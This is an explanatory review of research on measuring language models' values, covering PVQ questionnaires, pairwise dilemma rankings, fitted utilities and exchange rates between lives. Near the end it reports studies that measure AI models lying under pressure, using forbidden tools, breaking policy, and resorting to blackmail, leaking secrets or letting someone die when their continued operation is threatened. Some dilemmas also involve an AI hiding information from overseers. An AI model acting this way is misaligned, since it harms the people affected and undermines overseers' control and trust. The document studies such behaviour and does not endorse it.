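*Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to a values questionnaire with how they handle questions people really ask. In the first version, ten models rated ready-made replies to such questions. A later version, retitled *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, instead measures how likely eight open-weight models are to produce those replies. Choi and colleagues conclude that questionnaire scores alone are not enough evidence of how a model behaves.

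### An item and an everyday query

The questionnaire is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and colleagues built around ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One conformity item begins, "They believe that people should do what they're told." The PVQ-40 has forty items, and the PVQ-21 is a shorter version for large surveys. Each value's score is the average over its items, and the ten scores make up a profile. Choi and colleagues gave every item to each model with the options in both orders, at temperature zero.

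The everyday queries come from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which built a dataset from 104 real requests. Some are messages that users sent to chat assistants, and others are posts from Reddit or letters to the American advice column Dear Abby. In one letter, a person about to marry says the fiancé's father is seriously ill and asks what etiquette requires if the father dies close to the wedding date. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query, 520 in all. One reply to this letter advises cancelling the wedding for now, out of respect for the fiancé's family.

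In most earlier datasets, annotators labeled each text with the value they saw in it. Han and colleagues checked samples from two of these datasets against the value scores of people who identified with the texts. The labels matched for only 5% of the items in one sample and 10% in the other. For their own dataset, they recruited 681 people, who rated how similar replies were to their own thoughts and then filled in the PVQ-21. About 46 people rated each reply. A reply was tagged "conformity" if people's ratings of it had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.3 with their conformity scores. The advice to cancel the wedding got this tag because people who scored high on conformity tended to identify with it, whether or not a reader would see conformity in it.

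This procedure avoids annotators' stereotypes but produces many doubtful tags. With 46 raters, a correlation of at least 0.3 occurs by chance in about 2% of tests. The 520 replies and ten values make 5,200 tests, so about 110 tags would appear even if no reply were related to any value. The dataset has 286 tags. Wrong tags add noise to any profile built from them, which lowers the profile's agreement with a questionnaire even for a perfectly consistent model.

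### Turning replies into a profile

Choi and colleagues did not ask the eight models to choose among the replies. They calculated how probable each model found each reply, using the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next piece of text, or *token*. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a reply *r* with tokens *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ to a query *q*,

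log P(*r* | *q*) = log P(*r*₁ | *q*) + log P(*r*₂ | *q*, *r*₁) + … + log P(*r*ₙ | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ₋₁)

Every term is zero or negative, and a sum closer to zero means a more probable reply. Choi and colleagues score a value by averaging the sums for the replies tagged with that value within each query, then averaging the results across queries. For Qwen2.5-72B, benevolence had the highest score, −161.8, and hedonism the lowest, −204.9. Only the order of the ten values matters, because the raw scores are not comparable between models.

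The method needs no answer scale, and the model cannot refuse to answer. But the method measures expressed values only indirectly, because the model writes nothing. Choi and colleagues place it between a questionnaire and free writing.

### How far the two profiles agree

They compared profiles with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the eight models, the average correlation between the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 profiles was 0.74. The reply profiles had a correlation of only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 profiles and 0.28 with the PVQ-21 profiles. The last two columns of the table average the results for the two questionnaires.

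| Model | PVQ-40 with PVQ-21 | Questionnaires with replies, summed score | Questionnaires with replies, score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.43 | −0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.14 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.88 | 0.17 | −0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.85 | −0.09 | −0.59 |
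| Average | 0.74 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The gap between 0.74 and 0.31 is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.004 for the values), but 0.74 is a demanding benchmark. The two questionnaires share a format and much of their content, so their agreement is evidence of reliability, and almost any change of method would lower the correlation. The figures for single models are also imprecise, because with only ten values to rank, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant on its own.

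Summing log-probabilities also favours short texts, because each extra token adds another negative number. Suppose a model assigns two replies the same average log-probability, −2 per token. A reply of 80 tokens then scores −160 and one of 100 tokens scores −200, a gap nearly as large as that between Qwen2.5-72B's highest- and lowest-scoring values. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per token. Agreement with the PVQ-40 fell from 0.31 to −0.04, and with the PVQ-21 from 0.28 to −0.16.

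The two kinds of profile still differ under this check. But the slight agreement that the summed scores showed may have come from length. Benevolence ranked first in seven of the eight summed reply profiles, which could be simply because benevolent replies tend to be short. Averaging per token is also biased, since the later words of a long text are often easier to predict. The reply profile is therefore an unreliable standard for judging a questionnaire, because its ranking of a model's values depends so much on how the researchers handle length.

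The score also fails to compare replies to the same query with each other. Self-direction is scored on replies to 9 queries and power on replies to 45, and some queries have more predictable answers than others. A value can therefore rank high just because its replies answer queries of that kind. Subtracting the average score of a query's five replies from each reply's score would remove this effect.

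### Replies the models did not write

GPT-4o wrote all 520 replies, so a model may assign a reply a low probability because of GPT-4o's phrasing, even if it would give the same advice. To compare the fixed replies with the models' own, Choi and colleagues had each model write ten replies to every query, then ranked these and the five fixed replies by probability. The most probable fixed reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15 overall. For the two Gemma models the median was 11, so on at least half the queries all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any of GPT-4o's. For both GPT-OSS models it was 1, though a short fixed reply has an advantage here too if the model's own replies are longer. Choi and colleagues say that these ranks support using the replies to order values, but not to estimate how often a model would write those replies.

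The method also excludes most widely used assistants. It needs the probability of every token in a given text, and companies that offer models only through an API often don't release these probabilities. All eight models have open weights. The first version of the paper included closed models, because models only had to rate the replies on the six-point scale. Agreement between these ratings and the PVQ-40 averaged about 0.61, with 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for GPT-4.1 and −0.08 for the small GPT-4.1-nano.

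The choice of models may explain much of why agreement was fairly good in the version where models rated replies and poor in the version where researchers looked at what the models would write. Two models appear in both versions, and neither shows this pattern. For Qwen3-235B, agreement with the two questionnaires averaged just under 0.5 by either method. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was higher with probabilities (0.68) than with ratings (0.23).

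### What the same replies reveal about people

Choi and colleagues tested whether the replies were related to people's values at all, since a mismatch with the questionnaire would be unsurprising if they weren't. The test used 559 of the original raters, who had given 24,320 ratings. The researchers worked out the tags from four fifths of these raters. The questionnaire scores of the remaining fifth predicted which replies those raters identified with, and the result was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

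However, the relation was very weak, with a partial correlation of 0.06, or less than half a percent of the variance in single ratings. A small figure is expected because single ratings are noisy, and averaging ratings over many people gave a clearer pattern. But the comparison with the models is uneven, because people rated replies they read, whereas the models' scores are probabilities of writing them. Nobody knows how well a person's PVQ answers would predict the wording of their own letter to an engaged stranger. The check shows that the replies carry some information about values, but it doesn't show that people would pass the test the models failed.

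### Items that reveal what they test

Choi and colleagues argue that the mismatch arises because PVQ items make it obvious which value they measure. A model can recognise that an item is about benevolence and answer as a benevolent assistant would. If it does this for every benevolence item, its answers will be consistent even if benevolence does not guide its replies to users.

η² (eta squared) measures consistency as the share of the variation in a model's item scores that depends on which value an item belongs to. On the PVQ-40 it averaged 0.53, against 0.23 expected by chance. For the reply probabilities it was about 0.04, the same as chance. For people's average ratings of the same replies it was 0.08, against 0.02 expected by chance, so the replies group by value to some extent for human readers. These figures describe consistency within one model, and a later section covers whether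 items group together across many models.

Choi and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise the values by showing them each item with the definition of a value and asking whether the item measured that value. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed values and false alarms. The average was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for the everyday replies. Part of this gap may come from the doubtful tags, since a model can hardly recognise a value that a reply was tagged with by chance. The test was also stricter for the everyday replies, because the models had to say whether the text "primarily" measured the value.

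Recognisable items are a problem only if recognition itself produces the answers. People can also tell when an item is about obeying rules, and a sincere respondent will answer several such items in a similar way. To test whether recognition was producing the answers, Choi and colleagues rewrote all forty items to hide the value. For example, an item about someone who thinks people should follow rules even when nobody is watching became one about someone who waits at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m.

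The result gave Choi and colleagues some support but was not decisive. Average η² fell from 0.53 to 0.43, with declines in five of the eight models (p = 0.078). About two thirds of the consistency above the chance level therefore remained. Agreement with the reply profiles rose from 0.31 to 0.42. The rewording only partly worked, since the models' recognition score fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.63. On a personality questionnaire that they reworded in the same way, η² fell by half, from 0.49 to 0.24, and declined in every model.

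Any decline could also have an innocent explanation, since concrete items bring in details unrelated to the value, and these make even sincere answers less consistent. For example, one reworded stimulation item uses jumping off a cliff to illustrate a love of adventure, but someone who loves adventure may still refuse to do that. Choi and colleagues report no human answers to the reworded items, so the size of this effect is unknown.

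### Favourable answers

Social desirability bias might explain why models rate some values higher than others. Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show a human-like form of this bias in survey answers. In Choi and colleagues' results, Qwen3-235B gave itself the maximum score of 6 on benevolence and the minimum of 1 on power. But Qwen3-30B scored 6 on five values, including hedonism and achievement, which looks more like agreement with almost anything. Qwen2.5-7B scored below 3 on all ten values.

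A model with a high benevolence score could also give benevolent advice, so the score isn't evidence of bias by itself. A better test compares a model before and after *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Choi and colleagues did this for four pairs of models on benevolence, universalism and the personality trait of agreeableness, making twelve comparisons. Questionnaire scores rose in eleven of them, by an average of 0.88 points. The corresponding reply scores rose in seven and fell in five.

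Training therefore made the models describe themselves more favourably without a matching change in the probability they gave to favourable replies. It also raised consistency on the original PVQ-40 items, from an η² of 0.42 to 0.61, but not on the reworded ones (0.45 before and after). This fits the idea that assistants learn to give the expected answer when they can tell what a question is about. With only four pairs, the evidence can't reach conventional significance, and the problems with the reply scores also affect the comparison with replies. Training changed those scores in a similar way across the four pairs, but the changes didn't match the ones in the questionnaire.

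### Persona prompts

Choi and colleagues next prompted seven of the models with eight personas defined by gender, age, politics or education, such as "You are 80 years old or older". They compared the resulting shifts with real differences among 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey, which includes the PVQ-21. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the directions matched. It is 1 when two sets of shifts point the same way and −1 when they are opposite.

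On the PVQ-40, the models' shifts resembled the human differences, with an average similarity of 0.60 overall and 0.95 for people aged 20 to 39. But relative to the spread of values within a profile, the shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences. The reply profiles shifted less, and their shifts had an average similarity of −0.03 to the human pattern. A researcher who checked a persona only with a questionnaire would overestimate how well the model adopts that persona.

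Although the average similarity was near zero, it was −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one. In the survey, men's and women's differences from the overall average point in exactly opposite directions, so both prompts moved the replies towards women's values. Both education personas similarly moved the replies towards the values of university graduates. Adding any persona may have shifted the probabilities in a general way, perhaps by changing the writing style the model predicted. Choi and colleagues compared each persona's replies with the model's replies without a persona, which leaves in any shift the personas share, whereas comparing the male persona directly with the female one would cancel it.

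Models can exaggerate differences between groups outside questionnaires too. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the everyday replies under different personas, its left-wing persona scored 0.74 points higher on hedonism than its right-wing one. The difference between real left-wing and right-wing Europeans was 0.03.

### Self-reports and choices in dilemmas

Another way to avoid the fixed replies is to let models choose what to do. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote an action for each of the ten values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 four-option questions. In one, a mother learns that her former partner is taking their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose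 a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

Ten models, including the closed GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered these questions and the PVQ-40. So did 47 Americans, who each saw a little over a hundred of the dilemmas. The correlation between self-reported values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. This supports the finding that a questionnaire is a poor guide to what a model favours in concrete situations, and extends it to closed models. The correlation was only slightly higher for people, so the gap between self-reported values and choices is not unique to language models.

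The options may have influenced the choices as much as the respondents' values did. Every pair of models had nearly identical choice profiles, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00, and the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the human average, although individual people differed widely. One explanation is that some actions are better advice. Proposing a meeting is a sensible response to the mother's problem whatever the respondent values most. If the actions written for one value are usually the sensible ones, that value will rank first for almost any careful respondent. The forced-choice format also affects the choices, as the next section discusses.

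Huang and colleagues also found that the questionnaire was more sensitive to wording than the dilemmas. Across five versions of the instructions for each task, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 9.3% for the PVQ-40 and 2.5% for the dilemmas. A difference in this direction is plausible, but the two figures are hard to compare. The coefficient depends on where a scale starts. A mean of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.37 gives 9.3% on a scale from 1 to 6, but the same answers scored from 0 to 5 give 12.3%. The dilemma profile also averages over 15,000 questions and the questionnaire over forty, so quirks in single questions are more likely to cancel out in the dilemmas. The PVQ instructions also differed in meaning. One version referred to the model's "personality", another to its reasoning patterns, and a third to answering as if it were an individual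 reflecting on its internal state.

In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the action that best expressed it. The models were right 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who held the value, and Gemini had the largest average drop, at 3.9%. The high recognition rate complicates the explanation that questionnaire items reveal the values they measure. The values behind these actions were also easy to recognise, at least when the researchers named them, yet the models' choices did not follow their questionnaire profiles. Recognising a value may encourage a model to endorse it in a self-description, where agreeing has no consequences, but have much less influence when the model has to choose between courses of action.

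## Ranking values by pairwise choices

On a questionnaire, a model can rate every value as very important. Pairwise methods prevent this by making the model choose between two values, or between two actions that express different values. Researchers combine many choices into a ranking. Abstract questions such as "privacy or truthfulness?" produce a ranking of stated values, and choices in concrete dilemmas produce a ranking of revealed priorities. How well the two rankings match depends heavily on whether the model may also answer "equal" or "it depends".

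### Win rates and Elo ratings

The simplest score for a value is its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it wins. If a researcher compares four values and asks about each pair ten times, each value appears in 30 comparisons, and one that wins 24 of them has a win rate of 80%. This works well when every pair is compared equally often. In dilemmas, some pairs come up more often than others, so a value can have a high win rate just because it is mostly compared with values the model gives low priority.

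*Elo ratings*, which come from chess, allow for the strength of the opponent. The difference between two ratings gives the expected chance that A beats B:

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. After each contest, A's rating changes by *K* × (result − E(A)), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* controls how far one contest can move a rating.

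Suppose truthfulness and care both start with a rating of 1000, and *K* is 32. In the first dilemma, the model reports falsified data even though patients will suffer for it, so truthfulness beats care. The expected result was 0.5, so truthfulness rises to 1016 and care falls to 984. In the next dilemma, care wins. Its expected result was about 0.45, so it gains 17.5 points and rises to 1001.5, while truthfulness falls to 998.5. Each value has won once, but care is slightly ahead because its win came later. Researchers can remove this effect by fitting all the ratings at once, usually with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which finds the ratings that make the full record of wins and losses most probable.

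### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a ranking method called LitmusValues and a set of 3,000 dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. Its sixteen values, such as privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity, were drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas from short yes-or-no questions about risky AI behaviour. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

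Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled each action with the values that support it. When a model picks an action, that action's values count as winning against the rejected action's values. Human annotators checked the labels for 150 dilemmas and gave the values' support for the actions an average rating of 4.25 out of 5.

Most actions have several labels, which makes the wins hard to interpret. In one dilemma, the model chooses whether to downplay another AI's risks or report them accurately. Both actions have the label protection. Downplaying also has care, while accurate reporting also has professionalism and truthfulness. If the model reports accurately, professionalism gets a win even if only truthfulness mattered to the choice. The ratings therefore show which values tend to accompany the chosen actions, and a value's rating can rise because of the labels it usually appears with.

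Privacy ranked first or second for all the leading models that Chiu and colleagues tested. The rank of care varied more. It was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though. GPT-4.1's ratings for truthfulness and justice were 1086 and 1084, so truthfulness would be expected to win 50.3% of choices between the two.

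Chiu and colleagues also asked two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, directly about every pair of values, in both orders and five wordings. The Spearman correlation between the ranking from these direct questions and the ranking from the dilemmas was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. With sixteen values, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant, so these figures are evidence of neither agreement nor reversal between the two rankings.

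The dilemma rankings have some outside support. Chiu and colleagues compared them with results on HarmBench, which tests whether models go along with harmful requests. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the sixteen values correlated significantly with the HarmBench results, when about one would be expected to by chance. Many of the models are closely related and come from the same developer, so the evidence is weaker than 28 independent models would provide, but few studies of models' values include any such check.

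The answer format may bias the ranking. "Action 1" always means doing what the dilemma proposes and "Action 2" means not doing it, and Chiu and colleagues do not describe swapping them. The proposed action is often risky, such as hiding information from an overseer. If a model tends to choose "Action 2", or inaction in general, the values that usually accompany restraint would therefore rank highly.

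### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and varied the answer options. In the forced-choice format, a model had to pick one of two values or actions. In the expanded format, it could also answer that they were equal or that it depended. The table shows the three combinations they tested.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
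|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of answers to the abstract questions were neutral. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly picked an action, while some Mistral models almost never did. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from both rankings, and excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers from the correlations.

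They interpret the higher match in the middle row as a result of filtering. When a model can decline to answer questions on which it has no firm priority, its remaining answers reflect its real priorities, which also appear in its choices. More capable models had a better match in this condition (a rank correlation of 0.58 across sixteen models), but not in the other two. The filtering explanation is plausible, but the wording of the questions may also have changed. The new questions describe two values in conflict and ask which should generally take priority, whereas some of Chiu and colleagues' questions ask which value is more important. If the forced-choice condition used the older wording, part of the improvement could come from the clearer question.

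A further experiment raises doubts about the dilemma ranking. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking as a standing instruction and told it always to choose the action supported by the higher-ranked value. The match between the stated and dilemma rankings rarely improved and often got worse, consistently so for the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that such instructions are too weak to override a model's existing tendencies. The models may instead have followed the instruction but disagreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about which values supported which action, which could also produce a low correlation.

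### Why dropping neutral answers can raise the match

An invented example shows how the correlation can rise without the measure becoming more accurate. Suppose a model's choices in dilemmas rank privacy first, then truthfulness, care and creativity. A researcher asks the model about each pair of values ten times. It always places creativity below the other three, but has no general priority among those three. Under forced choice, a quirk of the wording leads it to favour care over both truthfulness and privacy, and truthfulness over privacy, each eight times out of ten. When it is allowed to answer "it depends", it gives that answer for all three of these pairs.

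| Value | Rank in dilemmas | Wins under forced choice | Wins after dropping neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 14 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Truthfulness | 2 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Care | 3 | 26 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Creativity | 4 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The Spearman correlation with the dilemma ranking is 0.20 under forced choice and 0.77 after dropping the neutral answers, although the model is the same in both cases. Dropping those answers removes every comparison that could have produced a mismatch, so the higher figure reflects only that the model ranks creativity last.

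Dropping the neutral answers removes made-up preferences, so the stated ranking contains fewer errors. But the ranking also covers fewer comparisons, and the correlation doesn't reflect how many fewer. A model that ranks half the pairs and one that ranks a twentieth could both reach 0.7. The correlation should therefore appear alongside the share of comparisons it covers, which is half in this example.

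The low correlations in the last condition need similar caution. If a model answers "it depends" to most dilemmas, its ratings are mostly noise because they come from the few that remain, and this noise pulls the correlation towards zero regardless of the model's values. Mahajan and colleagues accept that the correlation is unreliable there and recommend that future measures include neutral answers explicitly.

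### How forced choice can manufacture a preference

When a model must choose between options but has no preference, their order or wording can determine its choice. Asking in both orders cancels out a tendency to pick the first option, but not a leaning towards the more common word or the kinder-sounding phrase, which then looks like a value. Both dilemma studies also ran most models at temperature zero, which exaggerates weak leanings. At that setting, a model that gives "privacy" a probability of 51% and "care" 49% will pick privacy every time, just as it would if privacy had a probability of 99%.

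Khan and colleagues got a ranking of countries from GPT-4o only when they gave it no neutral option. The forced choice may have created that ranking, though a neutral option can also hide a real preference. Many real situations have no neutral option. For example, an AI that discovers falsified test results will either report them or not. Forced choices in realistic dilemmas are reasonable evidence of what a model would pick when it has to act, but weak evidence of how strongly it favours that option or whether the choice reflects a general ranking.

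### Fitting a utility to every outcome

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forced choices mostly don't contradict each other, although they should if they were mostly arbitrary. It concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as the models grow. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They asked in both orders and usually took ten samples at temperature 1, so they recorded how often a model chose each outcome, not just which one it favoured.

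They then fitted a *utility*, a number for how much the model favours an outcome, to each of the 500. In their version, called a Thurstonian model, the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. The test is whether these numbers also predict choices that the fit did not use.

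Larger models did better on this test. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of two outcomes, was also closer to the average utility of those outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues ran several tests of whether the result was superficial. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across seven languages. They also correlated strongly when the researchers rephrased the question, relabeled the options, or put long stretches of unrelated programming text before the question. Simple statistical models could predict a language model's utilities from its internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger language models. When asked open questions,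 such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest language models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. The finding that models make coherent forced choices is therefore well replicated.

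Coherence is better evidence of reliability than of validity. A model that always chose the more pleasant-sounding sentence would have almost no cycles in its choices, and its utilities would predict new choices very well. The consistency across languages makes such a shallow rule less likely, and the open-ended questions are some evidence that the utilities extend beyond choosing a letter, although those questions were also hypothetical.

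### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results are *exchange rates*, which express how many units of one thing are worth as much to a model as one unit of another. For each kind of outcome, such as saving *N* people from a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *a* is how strongly the model responds to larger numbers and *b* is the utility of saving one person. If two countries have the same *a*, the number of people from the first who are worth one person from the second is

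exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *a*)

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4o. They report that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it values its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

The exponential makes the exchange rate very sensitive to *a* and *b*. In an invented example where *a* is 0.5 and the two countries' *b* values differ by 1.15, the rate is about 10. If a change of wording halves that difference but leaves *a* unchanged, the rate falls to about 3.2. A small *a* also inflates the rate, so a large figure may come partly from the model's indifference to numbers. A model that hardly distinguishes between saving one person and saving five will have an extreme exchange rate even if it only slightly prefers one country to the other.

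The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar approach to models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries. For countries, the model must choose which of two it trusts more to be a force for good in the world, and which one's growing influence it would welcome more. The model sees each pair in both orders and gives a brief reason before it picks. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the picks into Elo ratings. The comparisons don't include quantities, so they produce rankings but not exchange rates.

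The dashboard presents its rankings as each model's own preferences and values. But the comparisons have no neutral option, and the Center for AI Safety excludes refusals when it calculates the ratings. If a model refuses most comparisons involving a certain politician, that politician's rating depends on the few it answered.

### Framing and answer order

One critic reran the exchange-rate experiment on GPT-4o with the released code and a small change to the options. The original question offered a choice between, say, 600 people from one group being saved and 500 from another. The new version added that the people in the rejected option would die. The critic found a rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life with the original wording and 1.7 with the new wording. The rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

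The new wording changed the size of the differences between countries but not their order. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* summarises the original finding as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives at roughly twenty times American lives. The critic's figures imply a ratio of about twelve with the original wording and two with the new one.

The critic argued that the models may be comparing pieces of news. In the original prompt, the model chooses which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, with no mention that choosing one group means the other group dies. News that someone survived malaria is simply good if it comes from Nigeria, but if it comes from the United States, where malaria is rare, it might point to an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news while valuing the two lives equally.

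*Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world, and that a version with explicit deaths describes different states, so the utilities should be expected to differ. He added that the models do not have a single utility function, and that letting them reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. This is a fair defence of the utilities as a measure of how models rate outcomes described in a certain way, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life, since the question never described a trade.

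The strong correlations in Mazeika and colleagues' own checks are compatible with the critic's result. A correlation across many varied outcomes depends mostly on the large differences between them. If a new wording shrinks the gaps between countries while the model responds to numbers as strongly as before, the exchange rates move towards 1, but the correlation can stay high.

The order of the options can also affect the answer. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking "A" indicates indifference. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the utilities better at predicting other choices.

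The model may instead have a constant bias towards "A" that strong preferences overcome and weak ones do not, which would also fit the same evidence. Averaging would still improve the predictions in that case, but it would record a weak preference as indifference. This hardly matters for a ranking of very different outcomes, but it matters more for claims about small differences, such as those between two similar countries.

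*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the size of stated preferences is coherent by asking models to judge how much a given person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, an extra $20 should make them indifferent to swapping the first for the second. The models' answers departed from this rule enough that Ford and colleagues concluded no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result applies only indirectly to their own, but it is another case where numerical amounts need to be tested separately from rankings.

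### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted utilities affect the models' work. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the model had ranked this outcome high, such as saving lives in a country it favoured, and in the other it had ranked the outcome low. A panel of language models then compared the two resulting texts without seeing the promises of funding.

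The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The judges could detect better work, since text written with an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. The models also didn't ignore the promised outcomes, because text written for a sponsor who would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against text written with no sponsor.

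Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model will act to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Their result is good evidence that the preferences don't strongly affect the quality of the model's writing, though the interval doesn't rule out a small effect. It is weaker evidence that the preferences don't matter at all. A conscientious translator might prefer one charity to another and do equally good work for both, but the preference would show clearly if someone asked the translator where to send a donation. Decisions in which the model allocates something between the groups it ranked would test the exchange rates more directly.

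## Whether a model's account of itself predicts its own behaviour

A language model can predict its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything about itself, so a correct prediction may be weak evidence that its statements about its values are reliable. Suppose a model says it would never give up a correct answer just because a user objected, and tests confirm that it rarely does. Most chat assistants might behave this way, and a model trained on a great deal of text about AI assistants could predict that, just as anyone can predict that a dentist they have never met will recommend flossing.

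A stricter test is whether a model's statements predict its own behaviour better than they predict another model's. Let *p*(A) be model A's predictions about itself across a set of situations, *y*(A) its measured behaviour there, and *r* the correlation between the two. The self-advantage is then

average of *r*(*p*(A), *y*(A)) − average of *r*(*p*(A), *y*(B)), for every other model B

Many comparisons of stated values with behaviour don't test whether a model's account of itself predicts its own behaviour better than another model's. In Huang and colleagues' dilemmas, for example, the models made nearly identical choices, so one model's questionnaire answers would predict another model's choices about as well as its own.

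### Nine behaviours and several ways of asking

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran this test on six small and mid-sized models and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three both with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted each setting as a separate model, which makes twelve. They measured nine behaviours:

- how often the model answers multiple-choice exam questions correctly,
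- how often it gives up a correct answer when the user insists on another,
- how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because the exam awards more points for it,
- how far its decisions on loans, jobs and parole depend on the applicant's demographic group,
- how often it lies when its instructions put it under pressure to,
- how often it uses a forbidden tool under escalating pressure,
- how often it breaks company policy while working as an airline's customer service agent,
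- how often it hands the airline's customer over to a human,
- how often it resorts to blackmail, leaks secrets or lets someone die in scenarios that threaten its goals or its continued operation.

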